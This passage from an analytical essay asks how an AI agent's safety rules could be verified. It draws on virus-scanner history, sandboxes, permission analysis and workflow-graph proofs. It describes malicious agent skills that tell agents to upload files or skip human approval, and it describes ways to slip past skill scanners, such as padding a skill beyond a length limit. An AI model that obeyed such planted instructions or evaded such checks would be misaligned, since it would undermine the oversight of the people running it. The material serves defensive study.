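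He infers from this that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate, which is too strong. Suppose the shop's agent can rewrite its prompts, notes and scripts without limit but has no access to the harness code that limits refunds. Its behaviour can keep changing for ever, and R1 will still hold. Gumbau Mezquita comes close to saying this when he notes that the theorem may not apply if the system can make only certain kinds of modification. He regards that restriction as a sacrifice of generality, but the sacrifice seems small for a refund agent.

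He makes a similar argument about supervision. A supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI too, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. This argument has some force if the supervisor must foresee everything the system might do, but much less if it only has to add up refunds.

A gate could also check each proposed modification but sometimes make mistakes. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for such a gate when the proposals never end. Over all the steps, the probabilities of accepting a dangerous modification must add up to a finite total. The probabilities of accepting a beneficial one must add up to infinity, or the system will in effect stop improving. A gate with a constant 1% error rate fails the first condition because the total grows without limit. To meet it, the error rate would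 have to keep falling fast enough for the total to stay finite, for example as 1/n² at step n.

### The price of a time limit

Time limits help an auditor more than memory limits do, because they are usually much smaller. If the harness stops every program after T steps, the inspector can find out whether a given program breaks R1 within that limit on a given input by running it for T steps in a sandbox with no access to real money. The question is therefore decidable, but this doesn't settle whether a checker could answer it sooner by reading the code.

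Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is right about every program can't be much faster than running the program. If D is a fast checker, a programmer can write the program d_T:

```
verdict = D(code of d_T, T)
if verdict = "permitted":  refund 501 euros
otherwise:                 do nothing
```

If D answers with a few steps to spare, its verdict is wrong whichever answer it gives. An always-correct D must therefore take about T steps on this program, up to a constant factor on ordinary models of a computer. The program is also short, since storing T takes only about log₂ T bits. This argument adds a time limit to the one Turing and Cohen used. According to *Free Agency and Determinism*, Lloyd used a similar argument about predicting the decisions of machines that must decide within a time limit.

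Setting T to 2^m gives the corresponding result for an m-bit machine. Any checker that is always correct needs on the order of 2^m steps for some program whose length is proportional to m. It also needs roughly m bits of memory. In the worst case, then, a perfect general checker can't do much better than exhaustive search. Individual programs may be much easier to check, as the proofs about five-state Turing machines showed.

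A perfect check may be quick enough for the shop. If its agent writes a script to refund postage after a storm and the container gives the script ten seconds, the checker can spend ten seconds or somewhat more on a trial run. A script like d_T then runs out of time before it gets the verdict. But the trial run doesn't have the real input. The theorem concerns a run on a fixed input, while the script will read orders and tool results that may not exist yet. Covering every possible input would again take the 2^L runs of the exhaustive test.

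Other hardness results for finite systems depend on less certain assumptions. In 2003, Diomidis Spinellis proved that reliably identifying viruses that mutate but cannot exceed a certain length is NP-complete. The length limit rules out the unlimited growth that makes some viruses undetectable. His proof shows that a reliable detector for one such strain could also solve *satisfiability*, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Franco and Gershenson place agent safety under finite limits among the PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest of those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

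Neither label proves that a task is infeasible. Nobody has shown that these problems lack fast algorithms, and worst-case hardness would not show whether a shop's own cases are hard. Gumbau Mezquita asserts that some safety specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure if P ≠ PSPACE. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. Pérez-Acle's bound needs no unproved assumption of this kind, because he constructs the hard program directly.

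### How often do the hard programs turn up?

Pérez-Acle also tested the construction. He built eight checkers, wrote a program to defeat each one, and ran the tests with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole limit was always right. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

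Random programs, which nobody designed to cause trouble, gave a very different result. He generated 2.2 million of them, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*. Only 1.6% were unsafe. With a horizon of 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs of 4 instructions, but the share it missed rose with length to 30.2% at 24 instructions. For those longest programs, the share fell to 2.9% with a horizon of 16 and 0.2% with a horizon of 32. At 64 steps the test missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and at 128 or more it missed none.

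The number 128 has no significance for a shop, because random strings of instructions hardly resemble software that people use, and an ordinary refund program might wait a month for a returned kettle before it pays. The difference between the two experiments is more informative, especially for an agent, because a stranger who knows the checker may send the agent a message that influences the code it writes.

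Longer runs did not remove every error. To check confidentiality, the test compared what a program published when a secret bit was 0 and when it was 1. It wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and this share did not fall as the horizon grew from 64 to 4,096 steps. Pérez-Acle traced the errors at the longer horizons to programs that publish the same endless sequence in both cases but at different speeds. Wherever the test stops, one run is ahead of the other, so the outputs look different.

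### Lists that leave programs out

A checker that is fast and never approves a violating program has to refuse some compliant ones, which is tolerable if the shop has no use for them. Let P be the set of all compliant programs, O the set of those the inspector is obliged to admit, and A the set it actually admits. The inspector needs

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the checker must admit every compliant program, O equals P, so A must also equal P and the impossibility result applies again.

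He measured how often some very crude lists refuse acceptable models, using small models for which a computer can work out the exact answer. One list admits a model only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. It refused 28.1% of all safe models with three states and 52.7% of all those with five. A confidentiality list that admits only models which publish nothing refused 64.7% of the compliant models with three states and 89.1% of those with five. Neither list admitted a forbidden model. Neither would work for the shop, whose agent has to issue refunds and send messages, so a useful list has to admit or refuse programs based on how they do these things.

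Linux's eBPF system, for example, lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a bad memory access could crash the whole machine. Before a program loads, a verifier follows its possible execution paths and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. The verifier rejects some harmless programs, which programmers then rewrite in a form it can follow. A model that writes scripts could do the same, so if one of the shop's scripts were wrongly rejected, the model might only need to try again.

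In proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, whoever supplies a program attaches a formal proof that it obeys the rule. The recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier, only check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that an AI system required to supply such proofs can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long. But a script for refunding postage should not need a long proof, and AI systems have become good at writing machine-checked proofs. Someone must still state the rule formally, which is straightforward for a limit of 500 euros but much harder for "no personal data".

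A computation budget changes the rule from one about what a program will ever do to one about what it does before the budget runs out. On Ethereum, a network that runs programs on a shared ledger, every transaction has such a budget, called *gas*. If the gas runs out, the network stops the program and undoes its changes to the ledger. The shop's harness can likewise stop a script after ten seconds, but it cannot undo the refunds the script has already paid or the emails it has already sent.

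## How did virus scanners cope with programs that rewrite themselves?

By the early 1990s, antivirus companies faced a version of the AI auditor's problem. They had to recognise programs whose code differed between copies and took its final form only while running. Cohen had already proved that no detector can be right about every program, so the companies looked for methods that worked on the viruses people actually wrote. Each method depended on some part of the virus staying the same, and virus writers kept finding ways to vary that part.

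### Searching for known bytes

The first scanners searched files for fixed sequences of bytes. Nachenberg (1997), who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, describes the routine in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*. An analyst picked out a sequence of machine instructions that appeared in every copy of a new virus and in no other program, then added this *byte signature* to the scanner's list. Christodorescu and Jha (2003), in *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, give a 24-byte signature for Chernobyl, a virus of the late 1990s that overwrote hard disks. The signature matches three versions of the virus, which differ mainly in the date they do their damage.

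From the start, searching whole files for hundreds of signatures took too long on the computers of the time, so makers designed scanners to search only the beginning and end of each file, where most viruses attached themselves. Later they narrowed the search further, to the instructions that run first. This made scanning much faster, but a scanner could miss a virus whose signature it had if the virus was somewhere unusual in the file.

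An encrypted virus consists of a body, encrypted with a different key in each copy, and a short routine that decrypts the body when the program starts. Only the routine stayed the same across copies, so analysts took their signatures from it instead of the body. Most of these routines had at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough to identify the virus, but Nachenberg notes that shorter signatures match uninfected programs more often.

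Later viruses, called *polymorphic*, also generated a new decryption routine for each copy. Some could produce too many routines to list. Analysts therefore wrote a separate detection program for each virus. This took a lot of skilled work, and the detection programs still flagged some legitimate software as infected.

In early tests on viruses built with one well-known polymorphic engine, most scanners missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10%. Ször and Ferrie (2001) explain in *Hunting for Metamorphic* that if the user replaces every flagged file with a clean backup, the missed copies remain and infect the clean files. Eventually every file on the machine may carry a copy that the scanner cannot detect.

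### Letting the virus decrypt itself

A polymorphic virus encrypts its body and varies its decryption routine between copies. Because a processor cannot execute encrypted code, the routine has to restore the body before the body can run, and in these viruses the restored body was the same in every copy. In the mid-1990s, several antivirus companies began to use this fact in scanners that ran each suspect program in an emulator, or simulated computer, before the user ran it on the real one.

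Nachenberg describes a scanner with three components. A processor emulator runs the program's instructions in simulated memory, where they can do no damage. A signature scanner periodically searches the parts of that memory that the program has changed. A control module determines how long to continue. If the file contains a known polymorphic virus, the virus's decryption routine writes the decrypted body into simulated memory, where an ordinary byte signature matches it. The scanner's makers don't need to understand the encryption, because the virus decrypts itself. Analysts could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

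The hard part was the control module, which had to determine when to stop emulating a program. Most files are clean, and no signature ever matches in a clean file, so the module couldn't simply continue until it found a match. Nachenberg gives two extremes. A scanner that emulated every program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but it would take about three and a half days on a computer with a thousand programs. A scanner that stopped after 15 instructions would be fast, but it could miss a virus whose decryption routine begins with instructions that do nothing.

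He compares the module's task to the halting problem. The comparison is loose, since a scanner with a fixed limit can simply run the program until it reaches that limit. But running the program still takes time. Stepan points out in *Defeating polymorphism* that emulated code runs much more slowly than code on a real processor, so a very complex virus could take unreasonably long to decrypt. He proposes translating the suspect code into instructions that the real processor could run safely at nearly full speed, so the scanner can run more steps in the same time. A clean result still means only that no known signature appeared before the scanner stopped.

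The simulated computer also has to resemble the one on which the virus would run. Nachenberg mentions viruses that might work only on certain older processors. A scanner could emulate each file once for each of about 20 processor types, but this would take too long for users to accept. Ször and Ferrie describe viruses that spread only on certain days, so a laboratory that tested its scanner on a Sunday might find nothing in samples that spread from Monday to Friday. They also describe a virus that infects nothing without an active internet connection. Ször and Ferrie expected some viruses to escape every emulated environment, however good the emulator.

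Emulation worked well against ordinary polymorphic viruses. Nachenberg judged in 1997 that the problem was under control, mostly because a virus writer might spend months on an elaborate engine that an analyst with an emulator could deal with in an afternoon.

### Programs with no constant body

A *metamorphic program* rewrites its whole code in each generation while keeping its function. It has no constant body, so it needs no encryption, and decrypting it would not help. According to Ször and Ferrie, an analyst could copy the complete decrypted body of a polymorphic virus from memory at some point while it runs and recognise it, but there is no such point with a complex metamorphic virus.

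One early virus, from 2000, rearranged its ten subroutines in each generation. This gave 10! (3,628,800) possible orders, but the subroutines themselves did not change, so scanners could still search for their bytes. Another family from the same year rebuilt itself with different filler and jumps each time, so byte signatures failed to detect it both in files and in memory.

*Striking Similarities* (Perriot, Ferrie and Ször, 2002) analyses Simile, a virus released in March 2002. About 90% of its roughly 14,000 lines of source code were for rewriting the virus. Before infecting new files, Simile translated its own code into an intermediate form, removed the filler left by earlier generations, rearranged what remained, added new filler and translated the result back into machine code. Earlier metamorphic viruses had mostly grown from one generation to the next, but Simile could also shrink.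 Some copies also had an encrypted body. An emulator could wait for the decryption, but the decrypted code would match no earlier copy. Other copies ran only on some starts, chosen at random, so a single emulated run might show nothing.

Perriot and colleagues found exact identification hard even for human analysts, who could not quickly tell whether a sample was a known variant or a new one. They called for in-depth analysis of the virus's code, because testing a scanner on a collection of copies was unlikely to show that it would catch every copy the virus could produce.

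Ször and Ferrie accept that beyond a certain level of metamorphosis "no reasonable number of strings" will detect a virus, but they describe other methods that analysts used. Zmist, a virus that mixed its code into its host's, often left the file with a data section whose declared size in memory was at least 32 kilobytes larger than its size on disk. Analysts could check for this difference, but compressed programs also have it, so the check raised false alarms. For some other viruses, a scanner could separate the code into instructions, ignore the filler, and check whether the essential instructions came in the right order.

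ACG was a metamorphic virus whose code looked different in every copy. Like any program, it had to make requests to the operating system. At one such request, two of the processor's registers (its small internal stores) held the same values in every copy of one class of the virus. A scanner could therefore emulate the program, stop it at each request, and check the two registers for those values, regardless of the code that had produced them. Most products still missed ACG from time to time, and detecting a single difficult virus could slow a scanner by 5 to 15%.

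Metamorphic viruses did not become dominant. Simile caused a minor outbreak in Spain, but it destroyed some of the files it tried to infect, apparently because its author could not debug something so complex. By 2006, according to Virus Bulletin's *Improving proactive detection of packed malware* (2006), most new malware was written in high-level programming languages, in which even polymorphic viruses are very difficult to write, so polymorphic viruses became much rarer. Malware writers turned to packers, which compress almost any program and so change its bytes. Using a packer took far less skill. The difficulty of writing the hardest-to-detect programs probably protected users as much as any scanner did.

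### Signatures based on meaning

Christodorescu and Jha tested how well three commercial scanners, from Norton, McAfee and Command, handled changes much simpler than Simile's. They took four known viruses, including Chernobyl, and made altered versions with extra instructions that do nothing and rearranged code that still ran in its original order. Two of the four viruses had been in circulation for years. All three scanners detected all four originals and none of the altered versions. Adding only the do-nothing instructions was enough to make Norton's scanner miss Chernobyl.

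Their own prototype, SAFE, detected all the altered versions without running them. Its signatures describe what code does instead of which bytes it contains. SAFE first breaks a program into blocks and draws a graph of which block can follow which, so the order of the code in the file no longer matters. It then labels each instruction or group of instructions with what it accomplishes, and labels filler as irrelevant. Finally, it searches the graph for a harmful pattern that contains placeholders. For example, a pattern might require that a program fetch a value into some register X and then add a constant to X, and it matches whichever register the program uses.

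The results favour SAFE more than a neutral test would, because Christodorescu and Jha chose the alterations and also designed the detector to withstand them. They left out encryption and report results for only four of the viruses they tried. No version of SAFE could recognise every piece of filler, because whether a stretch of code is equivalent to an empty program is undecidable, but they were confident that SAFE could handle the common kinds.

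SAFE was also slow. In class slides that share the paper's title, *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Lomas reports that it took about 16 minutes on one harmless one-megabyte program. Users already complained about scanners that took seconds. Four years later, in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007) concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware, even with more advanced detectors like SAFE.

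### What a sandbox run reveals

Security companies now run large numbers of suspicious files in *sandboxes*, which are isolated and often simulated computers that record what a program does. How long each file runs matters as much as it did in 1997. Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Every Second Count?* that researchers had mostly chosen running times by guesswork. To find out what companies did, they submitted a harmless program that reported back every ten seconds. Thirty-two sandboxes ran it, most for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes.

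Küchler and colleagues then ran 100,000 programs, about 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. They recorded each program's requests to the operating system and each *basic block* it executed (a short run of instructions with no branch until the end). Most programs ran for either less than two minutes or more than ten. Of all the blocks that ran, 98% had appeared within the first two minutes. A machine-learning classifier also did best at telling malicious programs from harmless ones with the data from those two minutes. These results give a company with hundreds of thousands of new files a day a good reason to stop each run early.

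The 98% figure is a much weaker argument that two minutes show what a program can do, because it is a share of only the code that ran within the 15 minutes. Küchler and colleagues estimate that their runs executed only about 10 to 40% of each program's code. If 250 of a program's 1,000 blocks run, the first two minutes reveal about 245, the rest of the run reveals another five, and 750 remain unseen. Some of the unseen blocks may be error messages that nobody will ever need, but others may run only after a certain command, on a certain date or against a particular kind of victim.

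They also excluded about a tenth of the programs because they showed little activity. Some of these were broken or lacked a component, but others had probably detected the sandbox and stopped. The figure therefore leaves out many of the programs for which ending the analysis early would be most misleading.

A program can also take new actions without running new code. In one malware sample that they plot in detail, over 90% of the code blocks that would run had appeared after three minutes, but only 16% of the requests to the operating system had. The program went on acting with code it had already used. This repetition adds little for an analyst who wants to classify the file, but it may be what violates a rule like R1, the shop's daily refund limit, since a second refund uses exactly the same code as the first.

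A sandbox's setup also affects how much malware activity it reveals. In *SoK*, Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 papers that used sandboxes and drew up guidelines from them. They advise users to make the sandbox look like a computer someone uses, to record network traffic from outside it, to test the setup on malware with known behaviour, and to start with a two-minute time limit but try others. They then ran 1,471 samples from eight malware families in two sandboxes. One had default settings, and the other followed the guidelines, with 18 extra programs, 280 fake documents and simulated mouse clicks. On average, the sandbox that followed the guidelines revealed between 1.6 and 11.3 times as much of the expected activity as the default one, depending on whether they counted changes to files, system settings, processes or network traffic.

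The guidelines may not fully explain this difference, because the experiment also compared two different products. The better sandbox was VMRay, a commercial product, and the other was a default installation of the free program Cuckoo. Even VMRay missed a lot. Only 26.5% of the samples from a family called Formbook produced malicious network traffic in it, mainly because the others checked for signs of analysis, and 72% of the samples from another family, Blacknet, crashed. A run with no visible malicious activity may mean that a program is harmless, or that it never started properly. Alrawi and colleagues conclude that no single setup suits every purpose.

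### Malware that asks a model for code

The Simile virus carried its own rewriting engine, which made up most of the virus. A program can now do without one by requesting code from a language model while it runs and executing what comes back. The file then doesn't contain the harmful code, even in encrypted form. A sandbox without a connection to the model would record the request and nothing after it.

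Such malware appears to be rare outside laboratories, although the evidence is thin. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI for *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026). Only 12, or 3%, had turned up on customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers, files that companies used to test their own defences, or conventional malware with the name of an AI product attached.

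None of the 12 samples is clearly a program that calls a model while running. Most were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program (it locks files and demands payment) whose author probably wrote parts with a model's help. Seven versions appeared within six days in January 2025. The sample that reached the most organisations, over 50, was a fake recipe application. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it executes, and that existing methods detect it. This is reasonable for FunkSec, which is an ordinary program once compiled, but it doesn't follow for a program that receives new code during each run.

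The count has other weaknesses. The data from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so we cannot tell from them how common this malware was when the report appeared more than a year later. Unit 42 also identified its samples by cryptographic hash, a number computed from a file's contents that changes if even one byte is altered. Searching by hash is therefore stricter than even the oldest byte signatures, and would miss any altered copy of the 405 samples.

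Malware that calls a commercial model over the internet needs a prompt and usually an access key that identifies a paying account. If these are stored in the file, an analyst can search for them as text without running the program. A prompt that asks for code to encrypt somebody's documents is strong evidence of the program's purpose, and the company that runs the model can cancel a stolen or misused key. But many legitimate programs also contain prompts and keys, so finding them shows only that a program may call a model. Even when a prompt's purpose is obvious, the analyst can't tell from it exactly what code the model will return.

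### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Like these programs, the shop's agent is unlikely to write the same code twice. If it writes a script to refund postage after every storm, the names will differ from script to script, and the order of the steps may too. Comparing each script byte by byte with an approved list would be as useless as using a byte signature against Simile. A tool like SAFE might do better, because it could detect that each script looks up the late orders and refunds the postage once for each.

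A metamorphic program changes its form but keeps its function. Every copy of Simile looks for files to infect and inserts a new version of itself. Because this function stayed the same, analysts kept finding something constant to search for, even if it was only the order of the essential instructions or two values in a pair of registers. An AI agent may also change what it does. With the same weights, prompt and tools, it may refund one customer, refuse the next and email a third, and auditors have no known original to compare these actions with.

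Emulation works less well on AI agents than on polymorphic viruses. A polymorphic virus decrypts to the same body in the laboratory as on a victim's computer, because everything it needs is in the file. Viruses that waited for a date or an internet connection were harder to detect this way, but an analyst who had the decrypted body could read the condition in the code. An agent's next action depends partly on messages that the laboratory doesn't have, and nobody can read the conditions for that action from the model's weights.

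An auditor also cannot rely on the finding that new code soon stops appearing, because an agent runs the same harness code and token-generation routine whichever action the model proposes. A single refund request might exercise nearly all of that code while giving the auditor almost no information about how the agent treats other customers.

In other ways the auditor is better off than the scanner makers were. They had to judge programs from strangers, some written specifically to defeat scanners, and customers would not accept a product that refused everything unfamiliar. The shop chooses its own agent and can insist on a harness that an inspector can read. Outsiders don't design the agent, though they can still try to influence it through its inputs.

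The method that worked on ACG carries over best to auditing AI systems. The scanner ignored the code and looked at the values in each request to the operating system. A refund call also contains values, an amount and a customer number, however the model arrived at them. But analysts could find the telltale values by comparing copies of ACG, because every copy in the class produced the same ones. The values in a refund call often don't reveal a breach of R1, so the shop also has to supply a record of the customer's earlier refunds.

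## What can be established about an AI system without running it?

An inspector who does not run the shop's agent can still read its permissions and harness code, its prompts and tool descriptions, and its weights. A clean result for the permissions can be a proof that holds whatever the model writes. A clean result for the prompts and tool descriptions is weaker evidence, because checks on natural-language text have error rates that vary with the kind of text. For the weights of a large language model, a clean result so far means very little.

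### What the agent has no means to do

Suppose the shop wants its agent only to answer questions and gives it no credential (a password, key or token) for the payment system. The payment system rejects every request that lacks one, so no tool call or generated script can issue a refund, whatever the customers write or the model's weights contain. The inspector can conclude this without knowing anything about the model.

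The agent must also have no indirect route to the payment credential, which the inspector can check in rounds. The inspector begins with K₀, the set of permissions the agent starts with, and forms K₁ by adding every permission the agent could obtain by using those in K₀. For example, permission to read the server's files brings with it any key stored in those files. The inspector expands each new set in the same way until a round adds nothing, which must happen eventually because the system has finitely many permissions. The final set is K\*. The agent can gain a new permission only by using ones it already has, so by induction on the number of actions it never holds one outside K\*. If the payment credential is not in K\*, no trace of any length contains a refund.

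This proof depends on a complete list of routes. An agent that cannot make payments may still be able to email a bookkeeper who can. McCann's browser leak came from such an omission, and Barke and Murali give another example. If a rule mentions only reading and sending email, an agent can read a message, leak a password and send the proper reply without breaking the rule, because the rule has no term for the leak. One of their remedies is to forbid every action that the designers have not explicitly allowed. If the designers then forget an entry, the agent cannot do part of its job, and somebody will soon notice. Agents that delegate work also need another of Barke and Murali's rules, which lets a sub-agent hold only permissions its parent also holds.

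A refund agent has to be able to pay, so the shop needs to narrow the agent's permissions rather than remove them. If the payment provider offers a credential that works only up to 500 euros per customer per day, that credential guarantees R1. For R2, the mail tool could refuse any address that isn't on the approved list. R2 then holds whatever the model writes, and nobody has to judge whether an email contains personal data. But the agent can't email anyone else, even when the message contains no personal data. And if the approved list includes every customer, the agent can still send one customer's details to another without breaking R2 as the shop wrote it.

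### Proving that no refund comes before a lookup

Permissions determine which actions are possible but not their order. Some developers fix part of the order in advance by building the agent as a *workflow graph*, in which each node is a step (a query to the model, a tool call, a human approval) and each edge is a permitted move to another step. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, present a tool that extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks and checks them without running the agent. The shop's graph might be:

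```
start   -> triage
triage  -> lookup, reply
lookup  -> decide
decide  -> refund, reply
refund  -> reply
reply   -> end
```

At "triage" and "decide", the model's output selects the next step, and the harness accepts only the steps listed. To prove that no refund can precede an order lookup, the inspector deletes "lookup" and its edges, then lists everything still reachable from "start": "triage", "reply" and "end". Any path to "refund" that avoided "lookup" would have survived the deletion, and "refund" would be on the list. Since it is not, every path to a refund includes a lookup. Xavier and colleagues use this argument to show that a human approval step cannot be bypassed, but it works for any required step.

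If a developer later adds a shortcut from "triage" to "refund" for regular customers, the same search finds the path start → triage → refund. The inspector can show the developer this path, but its existence is not evidence that the model would ever take it.

The proof does not show that the agent looked up the right order or refunded the right amount. And if the graph had an edge from "refund" back to "decide", the agent could issue five refunds after a single lookup. To require a new lookup for each refund, the checker has to track whether a lookup has happened since the last refund, which it can do with a three-state automaton. The states are "no fresh lookup", where it starts, "fresh lookup" and "violated". A lookup moves the automaton to "fresh lookup", and a refund then moves it back to "no fresh lookup". A refund in "no fresh lookup" moves it to "violated". The checker then explores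 every reachable pair of a graph node and an automaton state. With |V| nodes and |Q| states there are at most |V|·|Q| pairs, so the search is quick. If no reachable pair contains "violated", no run can break the rule.

Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes. Xavier and colleagues also ran the tool on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical defects. It found structural faults, such as a step with no way out, in five workflows and a missing human approval step in ten. It also found one rule violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. They acknowledge that these results show what the tool can detect, not how common the defects are in real products.

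An auditor should check what the tool takes as given. In one framework, it identifies human approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it might count a model step called "humanise_reply" as human approval. The rules can also be weaker than they appear. One example policy, `deploy -> F approve`, is supposed to ensure that new software is approved. By the tool's definition, a run violates this policy only if a second deployment comes before the approval, so a run that deploys once and ends without approval would pass.

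Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and call specification, the task of writing down the right rule, the field's bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. If a rule is mistranslated, a correct proof about it does not show that the system follows the intended rule.

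The method assumes that the graph is fixed in advance. Some frameworks can add agents or change the permitted moves during a run, and Xavier and colleagues note that the guarantee then lapses unless somebody checks the new graph. An agent that runs in a free loop, like the shop's original one, has hardly any graph to check. Its model can call any tool at any time, so deleting "lookup" leaves "refund" reachable and the check correctly fails. To get the proof, the shop has to give up some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive. Generated scripts raise the same difficulty, because a single "run script" node can run lookups and refunds in any order unless the harness also checks each call.

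### Scanning skills written by strangers

A system prompt may contain all three of the shop's rules, but nothing in the text makes the agent follow them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 216 runs of published agent add-ons and confirmed that 34 broke the applicable policy.

These add-ons, called *skills*, are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads into its context when a task needs them. Public hubs distribute them, and the shop might install one for handling returns. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a campaign, uncovered in February 2026, in which attackers placed hundreds of malicious skills on a hub called ClawHub. A malicious skill may contain no code and just tell the agent to upload a file to an outside address "for validation".

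Hubs therefore scan the skills they publish. The simplest scanners search for known patterns, much as early virus scanners did, for instance the words "ignore" and "instructions" close together. Others also give the files to a language model, which returns a list of findings with severity ratings, and a fixed rule then decides whether the findings justify blocking the skill. A scanner called skill-vetter goes further and directs a coding agent to open every file and judge whether the skill's requests fit its stated purpose, without executing anything. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Some of the results were:

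| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine, fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, fixed rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with the model Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector with the model GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter with the model Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Fixed rules do badly when the attack is an ordinary sentence. In most of the attacks that model-based scanners missed (64% to 90%, depending on the scanner), the scanner had identified the malicious content but let the skill through anyway. The most common reason with skill-vetter was that the skill contained no executable code. That is a sensible reason to clear a file on an ordinary computer, but not a skill, because an agent can act on instructions written in ordinary sentences.

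In 39 cases, the model never received the malicious text because the instructions exceeded skill-scanner's length limit. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) reports that a newer scanner caught 95% of the malicious skills in one benchmark and flagged 7% of the harmless ones, but the scanner's review of instructions also left out 34 skills that exceeded a length limit. An attacker could presumably pad a skill to exceed such a limit.

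An earlier survey that Yang and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones, or about one in 630. At the error rates in the table, skill-vetter would flag 146 of those malicious skills and about 6,200 harmless ones. It would pass the other 11 malicious skills along with some 92,000 harmless ones, so passing would reduce a skill's chance of being malicious to about one in 8,400. About 98% of the flagged skills would be harmless, which may be why users come to ignore warnings. On ClawHub, skillspector recommends against installing 45.8% of all skills.

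That calculation assumes the error rates carry over to new skills, which there is good reason to doubt. When Yang and colleagues ran skill-vetter with the same model on a benchmark they had not used before, it missed on average 109 of 154 malicious skills, or 71%. The same scanner can also get very different results in two studies. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, found that Cisco's scanner in its default configuration missed only 9% of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. The two studies used different samples and perhaps different criteria, since Truong-Le and colleagues judged some scanners by their number of alerts and Yang and colleagues used a severity threshold.

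A scanner that relies on a language model generates its verdict anew each time it runs, so it shares the property that makes agents hard to inspect. Yang and colleagues ran each such scanner three times with identical settings. On one collection of real skills, skill-vetter's verdicts differed between runs for 33% of the skills, and those of a scanner from Tencent differed for 64%. This collection was difficult because every harmless skill in it had originally been labelled "malicious", but the shop most needs a scanner for doubtful cases.

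Using several scanners does not resolve the doubt, because they rarely flag the same skills. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners examined 27,111 skills. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and just 33 by all five. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), three scanners examined 67,453 skill versions, and 82% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. The scanners disagree partly because some look for malware in the bundled code and others look for risky instructions.

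A scanner can also miss a sentence because no one told it to look for that kind of sentence. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to proceed without asking the user. Most of these lines just let a task run without interruption and are not attacks. Sanko and Tian estimate from 1.53 million skills that about one in 17 contains such a line, and 70% of the lines apply unconditionally. The better of two scanners caught at most 46% of the lines that reduce control, and fewer than 40% of the scanners' flags were correct. When Sanko and Tian gave the underlying model a precise definition of these lines, it caught 61%, and 71% of its flags were correct.

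An instruction in a skill never to ask for approval can remove a checkpoint that exists only as another written instruction. For example, it may override a line in a shop's prompt that requires the agent to get approval for large refunds. But the skill's wording doesn't affect the payment if the harness withholds the money until a person clicks a button.

### Descriptions of tools

An inspector who reads only a tool's description, as the model does when selecting a tool, may miss what the code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 outside tool servers. A model looked for agreement between description and code, then separately for disagreement, and resolved any conflict between its two answers. By this method, 9.93% of the tools did not match their descriptions. Most of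 the mismatches were about what the tool does, often because the description overstated it, but some tools had undisclosed effects. For example, a tool described as a weather query might also store the user's search history.

A scanner that reads only tool descriptions can raise false alarms and miss real vulnerabilities. According to *VIPER-MCP* (2026), one such scanner from Cisco flagged tools that were legitimately powerful, and missed vulnerabilities because they lay in how the code passed a caller's input to a dangerous operation. The inspector should read the code where it is available. The code for a tool on somebody else's server often isn't available, and the owner can change the tool after the inspection.

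Tools that are harmless individually can be dangerous together, even when their descriptions are accurate. For example, an agent with one tool that reads orders and another that sends email could move customer data out of the shop. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) tested a scanner that looks for such chains on a sample of 100 servers and confirmed 19 risky combinations. The scanners that examined one tool at a time were not set up to find them. The search resembles the calculation of K\*, with data in place of permissions. Both show what the agent could do with its tools, not whether it would.

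### What a proof about weights covers

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Formal verification of a network proves a statement of the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y,

where X is a stated set of inputs and Y a stated condition on the output. X may be infinite, so the proof can cover more than any number of tests could.

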